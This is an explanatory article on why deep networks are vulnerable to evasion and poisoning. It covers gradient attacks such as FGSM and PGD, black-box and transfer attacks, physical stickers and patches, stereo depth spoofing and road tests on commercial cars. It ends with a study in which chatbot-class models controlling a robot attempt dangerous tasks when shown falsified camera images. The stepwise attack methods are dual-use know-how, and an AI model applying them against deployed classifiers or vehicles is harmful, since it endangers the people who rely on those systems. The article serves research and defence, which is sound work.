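# Why deep neural networks are fragile to manipulated inputs, and why evasion and poisoning have no complete defence

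## What are evasion and poisoning, and what would a complete defence have to do?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on computer programs that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Since 2013, most of the work has concerned deep neural networks, the programs behind image recognition, speech recognition and chatbots. Researchers found that year that input changes too small for a person to notice could alter a network's output. Evasion attacks change the input of a trained network so that its output is wrong. The everyday name for this is input spoofing, and the usual example is a stop sign with a few added markings that a car's software classifies as a speed limit sign. Poisoning attacks change the data from which a network learns, or interfere with the training itself, so that the finished network misbehaves. Researchers have developed many defences, but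 none is complete.

### How a trained classifier works

Most of the research uses classifiers, programs that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. A small colour photograph, 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high, has a red, a green and a blue brightness value for each pixel, so the classifier receives it as a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255. The classifier turns this list into one score per class, say ten scores for ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and the class with the highest score is its answer. A neural network computes these scores in layers, using adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. Each layer multiplies its input values by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear step, and passes the outcome to the next layer. A "deep" network has many layers.

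Training is the search for good weights. The training program runs a labelled example through the network and computes the loss, a single number that is large when the correct class got a low score. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Together, these rates give the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the program moves all the weights a small step the opposite way. It repeats this with other examples, perhaps millions of times.

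The same procedure can hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the 3,072 input values. This gradient indicates which brightness values to raise and which to lower to increase the loss. Anyone with a copy of the network can compute it in about the time one training step on one image takes. Many evasion attacks start from this gradient.

### Evasion at deployment, poisoning at training

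Spam filters are a familiar example of both attacks, which they faced well before deep networks mattered. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how early filters worked well until spammers learned to insert innocent words into their messages and break up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. In this attack, called evasion, the spammer alters only the message, after the filter has been trained and put into use (deployed).

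An attacker can poison a spam filter because the filter learns from mail that can include the attacker's own messages. Suppose the attacker sends spam padded with many ordinary words. The recipients mark it as spam, the filter trains on it, and those words then count as evidence of spam. The filter starts to block legitimate mail that nobody has tampered with. In 2008, Nelson, Joseph and colleagues showed that an attacker with access to only 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a spam filter of the time, useless. They also built a targeted version of the attack that kept a victim from receiving particular emails.

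The oldest known case of poisoning comes from network security and dates to 2006, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its target was Polygraph, which generated signatures for worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. A signature is a pattern that a worm's traffic has in common and that a filter can block. In *Misleading worm signature generators using deliberate noise injection*, Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006) misled the system about what to block by producing suspicious-looking traffic that contained fake common patterns. *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song) compares defending a server against worms with defending an inbox against spam. In both cases, a program builds a classifier from a pool of harmless samples and a pool of malicious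 ones, and attackers write the contents of the malicious pool.

The difference in timing matters to the defender. An evasion attack has to work on each input the attacker cares about, and it leaves behind an altered input that someone might inspect. A poisoner acts before the model is finished, and the harm may surface months later on clean inputs. Backdoor attacks combine the two, since the attacker plants a hidden behaviour during training and later triggers it with a particular pattern in the input.

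### What the attacker knows, can change and wants

A defence can be judged only against a threat model, which is a statement of what an attacker knows, can change and wants. Dalvi and colleagues wrote down an early one in full. Their spam filter is a naive Bayes classifier that gives each word a number, the logarithm of the ratio between the word's frequency in spam and its frequency in legitimate mail. It adds up these numbers and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The attacker wants blocked messages to get through, knows every number in the filter, and can change any word, but each change carries a penalty. The best attack is the set of changes with the smallest total penalty that brings the total down to the threshold. The attacker makes these changes only if the penalty is smaller than the gain, since an advertisement that has been rewritten too heavily may no longer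 sell anything.

Having specified how the attacker behaves, Dalvi and colleagues could also compute the filter's best reply, and in their experiments that filter greatly outperformed an ordinary one. But the reply is designed for an attacker who expects a filter that takes no precautions. A spammer who finds out about the new filter can adapt to it, and the paper deals mainly with a single move by each side. Dalvi and colleagues also conceded that neither side would have such complete knowledge in practice.

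The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks along the same lines. It separates attacks on predictive systems, such as classifiers, from attacks on generative ones, such as chatbots, and then groups them by the stage at which they happen and the attacker's goal. An attack on availability makes the model useless to everyone, as the 2008 attack on SpamBayes did. An attack on integrity makes the model produce the wrong outputs that the attacker wants, and most evasion is of this kind. Attacks on privacy, a separate subject, extract information about the model or its training data. Vassilev and colleagues also list what an attacker can control: the training data, their labels, the model's parameters, the inputs at deployment, the source code, and the ability to send queries and read the answers. In practice, an attacker may control one of these without controlling another. Someone who uploads a malicious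 file to a threat-intelligence service may well get it into a training set, but its label will come from antivirus software.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send it queries or experiment on a similar model to guess how it works. Real attackers are usually closer to the black-box case, but researchers also study white-box attacks to learn how a system performs in the worst case, and because details of the model may not stay secret. In an adaptive attack, the attacker also knows which defence is in place and designs the attack to get around it.

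### Measuring a small change

For images, the usual statement of what an attacker can change is a perturbation budget, written ε. It is the largest change the attacker may make, measured by some stated distance. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single input value. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line length of the whole change, that is, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If δ is the list of changes, then

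‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ| and ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … ).

A common budget in research is an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255, which lets the attacker raise or lower every brightness value by up to 8 of its 255 steps. Changing all 3,072 values in the 32 × 32 photograph by exactly 8 steps gives an ℓ2 distance of 8 × √3,072, or about 443 steps. Turning one black pixel white changes only three values, by 255 steps each, and gives an ℓ2 distance of 255 × √3, or about 442 steps. The two changes are almost the same size in ℓ2 distance, but the second is about 32 times larger in ℓ∞ distance and far outside the budget. A person would see a faint grain over the whole picture in the first case and a single bright dot in the second, and would recognise the animal in both.

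The choice of distance therefore determines which attacks count, and a defence built for one distance may do little against changes that only the other permits. Both distances are convenient stand-ins for the real requirement, which is that a person can still recognise what the altered image shows, but neither measures what people notice. An adversarial example is an input that meets this requirement but that someone has deliberately altered in a way that makes the model err.

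Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier answers correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still answers correctly under attack within the budget. Suppose a classifier gets 940 of 1,000 test images right, for a clean accuracy of 94%. If an attack within the budget succeeds on 400 of those 940, the measured robust accuracy is 54%. If somebody later finds a better attack that succeeds on another 300, the figure for the same classifier drops to 24%. Running attacks therefore gives only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, since a stronger attack may not have been developed yet.

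The defender also cannot test every permitted version of an image. If each of the 3,072 values in a small photograph can take 17 settings, from 8 steps down to 8 steps up, the number of permitted versions has about 3,780 digits.

### What "complete" would mean

A complete defence would replace the search for attacks with a guarantee. For evasion within an ℓ∞ budget, the guarantee for an input x with correct class y would be

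f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where f is the classifier. For poisoning, the corresponding statement ranges over training sets: the model should give the right answer on x whichever k of its training examples the attacker has replaced.

A complete defence must provide a guarantee of this form against every attack within a realistic threat model, at an acceptable cost and with enough accuracy to make the system worth using. Without the accuracy requirement, a classifier that labels every image "cat" would qualify, because it is right about every image of a cat and no attack changes its answer. The threat model must be realistic because a proof that covers changes of 8 brightness steps does not apply to an attacker who uses stickers, which change a small patch of the image by much more.

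Some fields can guarantee security against every attacker. In cryptography's one-time pad, the sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message, combine the two symbol by symbol, and never use the key again. For any intercepted text, every message of the same length has exactly one key that would have produced it, and all keys are equally likely. The interceptor therefore learns nothing except the length, even with unlimited computing power. Vassilev and colleagues write that modern cryptography often relies on algorithms with information-theoretic security proofs like this one, and that the widely used learning algorithms have none. The comparison is a little generous to cryptography, because most encryption in daily use rests on the unproved assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, partly because keys as long as the message are inconvenient. But that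 assumption is explicit and narrow, and people have been trying to break it for decades.

Part of the difference is that a cryptographer can write down exactly what must never happen. An image classifier would have to agree with people about every image an attacker could produce, and nobody has a formula for which images people would call cats.

### NIST's judgement

When NIST presented an earlier edition of its taxonomy in January 2024, it warned that no foolproof method existed for protecting AI systems from misdirection. The March 2025 edition, AI 100-2e2025, is no more optimistic. Although the literature had grown by more than 11,000 papers since 2021, Vassilev and colleagues still judged many of the advances against attacks to be "empirical and limited in nature". Developers adopt them because they appear to work, and a new kind of attack may defeat them. That edition is the latest final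 version, but on 9 November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of its successor, which focuses on attacks against agentic systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. NIST is taking comments on the draft until 18 December.

Vassilev and colleagues name three obstacles. One is that the qualities people want from a system conflict. Models optimised for accuracy alone tend to do badly under attack, while models optimised for robustness may lose accuracy on ordinary inputs and may treat groups of people less fairly. Some poor designs can be improved in either accuracy or robustness without losing any of the other. Once a developer has made those improvements, any further gain in robustness reduces accuracy, and how much accuracy to give up depends on what the system is for.

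According to the taxonomy, fully robust systems "may be mathematically impossible without additional assumptions". The claim is tentative because the results behind it concern particular tasks. One result rules out reliable detection of inputs from outside the training distribution when they overlap with normal ones. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) goes further and concludes that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt to a language model. However, the unprovable statement in its proof concerns the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt, and a filter that blocks every prompt would be a counterexample to the conclusion.

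Defences are also hard to evaluate. Reliable benchmarks are scarce, and papers make such different assumptions that their results often cannot be compared. A defence also has to hold against attacks that nobody has thought of, so the people who propose it ought to try hard to break it themselves. That work is slow and difficult, and any weakness they find makes their reported results worse. Vassilev and colleagues report that, as a result, new defences often look very powerful but soon fall to a type of attack that their designers did not foresee.

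## How can a change too small to see alter a network's answer?

A network that classifies thousands of unfamiliar photographs correctly ought to give the same answers when the brightness values move by a step or two. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, checked this assumption and found it false for every network they tried. They took an image x that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong class l, and searched for the smallest change r that would produce it:

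minimise ‖r‖₂ such that f(x + r) = l and every value of x + r lies between 0 and 1.

Brightness here runs from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. This problem is hard to solve exactly for a deep network, so they minimised a compromise instead,

c·‖r‖ + L(x + r, l),

where L is the loss computed as if l were the correct class. A large c keeps the change small, while a small c gives priority to the wrong label. They varied c until they had a small change that produced l. The search used a standard optimisation routine, L-BFGS, which relies on gradients.

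They ran the search on several small networks that read handwritten digits, on AlexNet, then a well-known photograph classifier, and on QuocNet, a network with about a billion weights trained on about 10 million YouTube images. It succeeded on every image they tried. AlexNet labelled randomly chosen photographs as ostriches after the changes, although it had classified the originals correctly. The average change over 64 examples was 0.0065, or fewer than 2 of the 255 brightness steps. On the handwritten digits, the deliberate changes reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise about sixteen times larger left it at 51%, even though the noise made the digits hard for people to read. Biggio and colleagues independently developed a similar gradient method in the same year, as Vassilev and colleagues recount.

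The altered images also affected networks that were not used in the search. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 digit images into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Images altered to defeat the first network caused errors in the second 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. The effect was small, but the search had stopped as soon as an image crossed the first network's boundary between classes, so there was little reason to expect the image to cross the second network's boundary too. When the researchers enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size.

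Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples form tiny pockets, too improbable to appear in a test set but so densely scattered that one lies near almost every image. Researchers proposed a simpler explanation a year later.

### Many small changes that add up

A classifier with no layers can separate cats from dogs by a weighted sum. It multiplies each input value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, then adds the results and a constant b to get a score s. A positive score means "cat", and the classifier's confidence in that answer is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose the input is the small colour photograph with 3,072 values, every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02, and the budget ε is 8/255, or about 0.031. If a photograph of a cat scores 1.5, the classifier's confidence is 82%.

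The attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight by 0.031 and raises every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each of these shifts takes about 0.0006 off the score, which is negligible. But there are 3,072 of them and they all push the same way, so together they take off

ε · Σ|wᵢ| = (8/255) × 3,072 × 0.02 ≈ 1.93.

The score falls from 1.5 to −0.43, the confidence in "cat" falls to 39%, and the answer becomes "dog". (This assumes that no value was already so close to black or white that it could not move the full distance.)

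Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by 0.031. The picture has changed by exactly as much, in both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distance. But about half the shifts raise the score and half lower it, and they nearly cancel. The typical size of what remains grows with the square root of the number of values, so it is

ε · √(Σwᵢ²) = (8/255) × √3,072 × 0.02 ≈ 0.035.

The typical effect of random noise is about 55 (√3,072) times smaller than the attacker's, and the confidence stays between 81% and 82%. To change the answer, the noise's effect would have to be 43 times its typical size, which practically never happens. A classifier can therefore be very reliable on photographs with random grain and still fail when an attacker chooses the grain.

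*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that an attacker can move a linear classifier's score by εmn, where ε is the largest change allowed to each input value, m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of input values. If m stays the same, the effect on the score grows in proportion to n, even though the limit on each change does not. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so if the weights are equal in size, the attacker can move the score √150,528, or about 388, times as far as random noise of the same size typically would. In practice a classifier with more inputs may have smaller weights, so the score need not move further, but shrinking all the weights leaves this ratio unchanged. The ratio is lower if a few large weights dominate the sum.

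Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and an ε of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A change of that size is visible, but people can still read the digits easily. Dalvi and colleagues' spam filter was also a weighted sum, and a spammer exploits the same arithmetic by adding innocent words to a message.

### From weighted sums to deep networks

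A deep network is not a weighted sum, but near any given image it often behaves much like one. In many networks the non-linear step just replaces negative numbers by zero and passes positive ones on unchanged. As long as a small change to the image does not push any of these numbers across zero, the scores respond to it exactly as a linear classifier's would. Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that networks are vulnerable because designers choose such nearly linear parts, which make training easier. The gradient now does the job of the weights. For a small change δ,

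L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ,

where gᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises with input value i.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) examines this approximation geometrically. The images that a network assigns to one class fill a region of the space of possible images, and the shortest harmful change goes straight from the image to the edge of its region. If the input has d values, typically only about 1/√d of a random change's length lies along that shortest path. If the edge is flat, random noise must therefore be about √d times as long as the shortest harmful change to reach it. The paper proves that this ratio still holds, up to constant factors, if the edge curves only slightly. For the photographs it used, √d is about 400.

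Fawzi and colleagues tested an intermediate case, in which the attacker can use only m randomly chosen directions in the d-dimensional input space but picks the worst combination of them. The theory predicts that the shortest harmful change is √(d/m) times as long as an unrestricted attacker's. On four trained networks, with m as low as 1% of d, the measured average was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. An attacker limited to 1% of the directions therefore needs a change only about ten times as long, which may still be hard to see. The researchers did not measure the boundaries' curvature directly, because that is difficult in so many dimensions, but in two-dimensional slices the boundaries looked nearly flat except where several classes met.

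Depth can also amplify a change. Szegedy and colleagues calculated the maximum factor by which each of AlexNet's eight weighted layers could stretch a change, and found values between 2.75 and 11. The product of these values, about 790,000, is only an upper limit for the whole network, because one layer may hardly stretch a change that the previous layer stretched strongly. The calculation therefore doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist, although a small product would have ruled them out.

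### Following the gradient

Goodfellow and colleagues turned the linear argument into an attack that needs only one gradient. In the fast gradient sign method, the altered image is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)),

where y is the correct class and ∇ₓL is the list of the rates gᵢ. The sign function keeps only whether each rate is positive or negative, and every input value moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. It makes no difference how large a rate is, because an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker move one value without giving up any movement in another. Against a linear classifier with two classes, no attack within the budget does more damage.

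Deep networks were also vulnerable to it. At an ε of 0.25, one of the digit networks that Goodfellow and colleagues tested misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They also demonstrated a changed answer from GoogLeNet, a photograph classifier, at an ε of 0.007, roughly the smallest difference in brightness that an ordinary image file can record.

The weakness of the method is that the gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the original image. Further out, some of the numbers inside the network cross zero, and the direction in which the loss rises fastest changes. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, therefore takes many small steps and computes a new gradient after each one. (The name is a little confusing, since the attacker is climbing the loss. Climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.) The update is

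xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y))),

where α is the size of a step and Π is the projection that keeps the image within the budget. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget, by adding to each input value a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Move any value that is now more than ε from its original back to the limit, and do the same for any value that has left the valid range of brightness.
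5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, say 20 times.
6. Start again from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

If a pixel value is 100, the budget is 8 steps of brightness and α is 2, the value may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If it starts at 105 and the gradient is positive, it goes to 107 and then to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. By then the other 3,071 values have also moved, and the gradient for this one may have turned negative, in which case it goes down to 106. The one-step method would have left it at 108. Steps of a quarter of the budget are common. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses 20 of them, with three random starts, on a small network that sorts pictures of clothing, and reports that the loss had levelled off before the last step.

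The additional steps make an attack much more likely to succeed. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports a benchmark of attacks on ResNet-50, a standard photograph classifier, with a budget of 16/255. The one-step attack succeeded on 49.2% of images, while ten smaller steps within the same budget succeeded on 99.6%. The gap is narrower for networks trained to withstand attacks. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes one such network, which correctly classified 87.3% of small colour photographs when they were unaltered. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20. Testing with the one-step attack alone would have overestimated the network's robustness by about ten percentage points.

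PGD could get stuck on a low peak, since the loss has many separate peaks within the budget. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks it reached were far apart but almost equally high, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much higher peaks. Their experiment cannot rule out a rare, isolated peak that gradients do not lead to.

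### Choosing the wrong answer, and one change for most images

The attacks so far are untargeted, so any wrong answer counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the answer, as Szegedy and colleagues did with the ostriches. Only the loss changes: the attacker computes it for the desired class instead of the correct one and moves the input to lower it. This is harder, particularly with a thousand classes, because the image has to end up in the desired class's region instead of anywhere outside its own.

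All these attacks compute a new change for every image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) found single changes that each alter the network's answer on most images. The algorithm starts with a change v set to zero and goes through a collection of photographs. Whenever adding v to a photograph fails to alter the network's answer, the algorithm computes the smallest extra change that would alter it, adds this to v, and trims v to stay within the size limit. It goes through the collection repeatedly until v alters the answer for a large enough share of the photographs.

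Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 photographs to compute one such change for each of six networks, shifting no pixel by more than 10 of the 255 brightness steps. When they added each change to 50,000 other photographs, between 78% and 94% of the answers changed, depending on the network. For GoogLeNet, even a change computed from 500 photographs, fewer than one for each of the thousand classes, altered more than 30% of the answers. These figures include some answers that were already wrong, so they are not quite error rates.

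In the linear example, a universal change is expected because the weights, and therefore the worst direction, are the same for every image. A deep network has a different gradient at each image. Even so, on one network a universal change altered 85% of answers, while a random change of the same ℓ2 length altered 10%. If the gradients were unrelated, the universal change would have done hardly better than the random one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the shortest harmful changes for many photographs and found that most of them lay close to a small set of shared directions. A random mixture of the 100 most important directions altered 38% of the answers on new photographs. The boundaries around different images evidently run roughly parallel in many places, so the same change can move many images across them.

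### Attacking without the weights

An attacker who can only send queries cannot compute a gradient but can estimate it. If the model returns its scores, the attacker can raise each input value slightly in turn and measure how much the score changes. For the small photograph, a full estimate takes 3,073 queries, one for the original and one for each value, and PGD needs a new estimate at every step. Attackers therefore look for ways to use fewer queries, such as testing random combinations of values. The rule of Fawzi and colleagues helps explain why this can work, since even a small random selection of directions usually contains a fairly short harmful change.

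Other models return only the final label. Small changes to the image then usually have no visible effect, because the label stays the same until the image crosses a boundary. The Boundary Attack, the first method for this case, starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and takes random steps along the boundary towards the original, discarding any step that restores the correct label. It ends with an image close to the original that the model still misclassifies. Later methods need fewer queries because they use the labels near the boundary to estimate its direction. Recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Keeping the weights secret therefore makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

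The attacker can also build a substitute for the target model. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, asked the target to label a small set of images and trained their own network, the substitute, on those labels. They then generated new images by shifting the existing ones in the directions that changed the substitute's output fastest, had the target label those too, and retrained the substitute. Random noise images had not been informative enough to train a usable substitute. Since they had the substitute's weights, they could compute its gradients, use them to make adversarial examples, and send those to the target.

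Papernot and colleagues tested this on models that MetaMind, Amazon and Google had trained automatically for the researchers' accounts. The researchers knew neither the type of model nor its weights. The MetaMind model misclassified 84% of the altered images, Amazon's 96% and Google's 89%. For Amazon and Google, the substitute was a simple linear classifier. These models were small by today's standards, but the experiment showed that an attack can transfer to a system whose internals the attacker has never seen.

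Transfer is hard to explain if the errors lie in scattered pockets, because there is no obvious reason for two networks to have pockets in the same places. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image steadily further along the gradient's sign and found that the wrong answers formed broad, continuous stretches. Any direction that agrees well enough with the gradient can cause an error. Two networks that have learned similar functions from similar data will have similar gradients, and Papernot and colleagues found that the gradients of their substitute networks correlated with the target's. Networks also often make the same mistake. When a deep digit network and a linear classifier both erred on an altered image, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time.

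The attack that works best on one network may not transfer best to others. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a ten-step attack defeated ResNet-50 almost every time. The same attack succeeded on only 36.5% of images against VGG-16, a network of the same broad family, and on 7.5% against a vision transformer, which has a different architecture. The cruder one-step attack did better on both (54.6% and 11.9%). Taking many steps fits the change to peculiarities of the substitute that other networks do not share. Newer attacks avoid this by averaging gradients over nearby points or over many distorted copies of the image. The best attack that transforms the input in this way succeeded on 98.8% of images against VGG-16 and 90.6% against the vision transformer.

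Those figures are for untargeted attacks with twice the usual budget. Making an unseen network give one particular wrong answer is considerably harder. The best targeted attack of the same kind reached a success rate of 41.5% on the vision transformer, even with 300 steps instead of 10. Transfer also depends on how the target was trained. The attack-resistant network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 87.3% on unaltered images, 86.0% on altered images computed on an ordinarily trained copy of the same design, and 64.2% on those computed on an independently trained resistant copy.

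## Which systems in use have been fooled, and how reliably?

Most of the attacks described so far alter image files on a researcher's computer, where the attacker controls every pixel. A system in use usually gets its images from a camera, and its maker keeps the weights secret and builds the network into a larger product. Evidence on how well attacks carry over to such systems comes from laboratory demonstrations on models that researchers can inspect, researchers' tests of commercial products, and records of criminals' attempts. Success rates are often above 80% in the laboratory, vary far more on commercial products, and are mostly unknown for criminals.

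### Patterns that survive a camera

A change to an image file reaches the network exactly as the attacker computed it, but a printed pattern gets distorted on the way. A US stop sign is about 75 centimetres wide. If it spans 75 pixels in a car's camera image at 10 metres, it spans only 15 at 50 metres. Each pixel then averages over an area that 25 pixels covered at 10 metres, so a fine grain of lighter and darker dots mostly cancels out. Viewing the sign at an angle also squeezes the pattern, sun and shade shift its brightness, and a printer cannot reproduce every colour.

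Attackers deal with this by optimising the pattern over many simulated views at once. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), who named the method expectation over transformation in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, looked for the change δ that minimises the average loss

E[L(t(x + δ), l)],

where l is the wrong answer the attacker wants, t is a random view and E is the average over all the views the attacker expects. At each step, the program draws a batch of views with different distances, angles and lighting, computes the gradient for each, averages the gradients and adjusts the pattern. Details that help in one view and hurt in another average out, which favours strong, coarse shapes. These are usually visible, so the attacker counts on people taking them for graffiti or decoration.

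Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with such a pattern on its shell. A standard photograph classifier called it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from different viewpoints and a turtle in only 2. The stop sign with added markings comes from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018). Black and white stickers made a classifier label the sign as a speed limit, as the attackers intended, in all of the laboratory photographs and in 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving car. Both teams had full access to the networks they attacked, and neither network was controlling a vehicle.

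In recent experiments, the network does control a robot. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026), the model OpenVLA turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. It put a yellow duck into a blue bowl in 19 of 20 trials without an attack, but in only 5 of 20 with an adversarial patch. *PASA-KV* (2026) reports a larger effect on another robot controller, FastWAM, which failed all ten attempts at each of three tasks, such as putting a pen in a cup. However, the researchers pasted that patch digitally into the image from the robot's head camera, so they did not test whether it would still work when printed and seen from different angles or in different light. The controller failed even though it also received unaltered images from a camera on the robot's wrist.

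### Errors in measured distance

Many vehicles and robots estimate distance with two cameras mounted side by side. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and the nearer it is, the larger the shift. If the cameras are B metres apart and have a focal length of f pixels, an object that shifts by d pixels is at a distance of

Z = f·B/d.

With f = 1,000 and B = 0.12, a car 12 metres away shifts by 10 pixels. To measure the shift, the software has to find the same detail in both images. If the back of the car carries stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, shifts of 5, 10 and 15 pixels all match equally well, and the car could be 24, 12 or 8 metres away.

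The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how a team led by Sara Rampazzi exploited this ambiguity. When the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, an autonomous vehicle's perception system misjudged part of it as close enough to trigger automatic braking. They found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. The announcement gives no success rates. Rampazzi points out that regularly spaced objects, such as fence slats, can cause the same error without an attacker. Her team's fix for conventional software recognises repetition and avoids choosing a wrong match. The team also modified the AI models.

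How simple the pattern can be probably depends on how it reaches the scene. In *DepthVanish* (2025), plain repeated textures did poorly as physical patches, but stripes with optimised gaps fooled several stereo models and a commercial RealSense depth camera. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) optimises a texture for an entire car to work from many angles and distances, but its physical test used a 1:30 scale model car.

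An attacker with brief access to a camera can fool a depth model without changing the scene. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) shows that scratches on a camera's transparent cover can make depth models place cars up to 32% closer or 36% farther away than without the scratches. Because the scratches stay on the camera, one set can work on many scenes. Scratching one of the two covers on a commercial stereo camera also corrupted its joint depth estimate, despite the clear view through the other cover.

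### Traffic signs and commercial cars

A network's wrong output does not always make the product that uses it act wrongly. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed limit signs consistently fooled one commercial car's recognition system in real driving. Later studies either tested one vehicle model at a time or did not test commercial cars.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried to make cars miss a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign by covering parts of it with printed patches. They borrowed or rented four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from leading brands in the US. They rebuilt the three published attacks that had already transferred between academic models in physical tests, and computed each attack on two publicly available detectors. They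 tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector three times each on a rooftop car park, on sunny afternoons, driving at 5 mph from about 50 metres away.

Two of the 30 combinations succeeded in all three runs, and the other 28 failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between academic models in the original papers. The rebuilt attacks fooled the detectors they were computed on in 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of cases, close to or above the published figures, so poor reproduction is unlikely to explain the gap. Success between academic models also did not predict success on cars. The attack with the best published transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while the one with the worst, 18.9%, produced one of the two successes.

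Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, which still recognised altered speed limit signs. Three runs per combination are few, since an attack that works half the time would fail all three in one case out of eight. But 84 failures without a single success make an attack that works on most cars unlikely.

Wang and colleagues found part of the explanation in how the cars use their detections. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment at which the car might detect it. To make the car register a sign that does not exist, it has to work only once. Suppose there are n such moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others. Then

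P(hidden) = pⁿ and P(false sign registered) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an attack works on 90% of individual images (p = 0.9) and must work on all 10 (n = 10), it hides the sign 35% of the time. With p = 0.5, hiding succeeds about once in a thousand approaches, while a false sign almost always succeeds. In practice, consecutive images are similar, so the real gap is smaller. Still, when Wang and colleagues recalculated published results with the memory included, some hiding attacks with reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% dropped to 6.6% or less, even though the attacker had full access to the model.

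The memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop sign detection, and the car that two attacks fooled does have it. Attacks also often fail to transfer to an unfamiliar network, as the benchmark figures for different architectures showed. The road tests covered only attacks that hide signs, although false signs are the greater danger for a car with this kind of memory.

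### Robots run by general-purpose models

Some robots are now controlled by the same large models that power chatbots. *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* (Antipov, 2026), a news article on the Russian site SecurityLab, describes RoboSpoof, a test by the robotics research group Robocurve. Five models took turns controlling a real robot with two arms and three cameras: Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Each received five instructions that it should have refused after looking at the scene, such as to stab an object that was in fact a baby doll, or to pour a person a drink from a bottle labelled as bleach.

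The researchers ran 300 trials with clear images, 300 with blurred ones and 300 with falsified ones. The falsified images showed an apple in place of the doll, a saucepan in place of the toaster, and the bottles of chemicals with the labels of ordinary drinks, but the objects on the table stayed the same.

| Camera images | Attempts at the dangerous task | Share of 300 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 81 | 27% |
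| Blurred | 263 | 88% |
| Falsified | 291 | 97% |

Gemini 4 Argon attempted the task least often, in 45% of the blurred trials and 85% of the falsified ones. The other four models attempted it in 97% to 100% of the blurred trials and hardly ever refused when the images were falsified.

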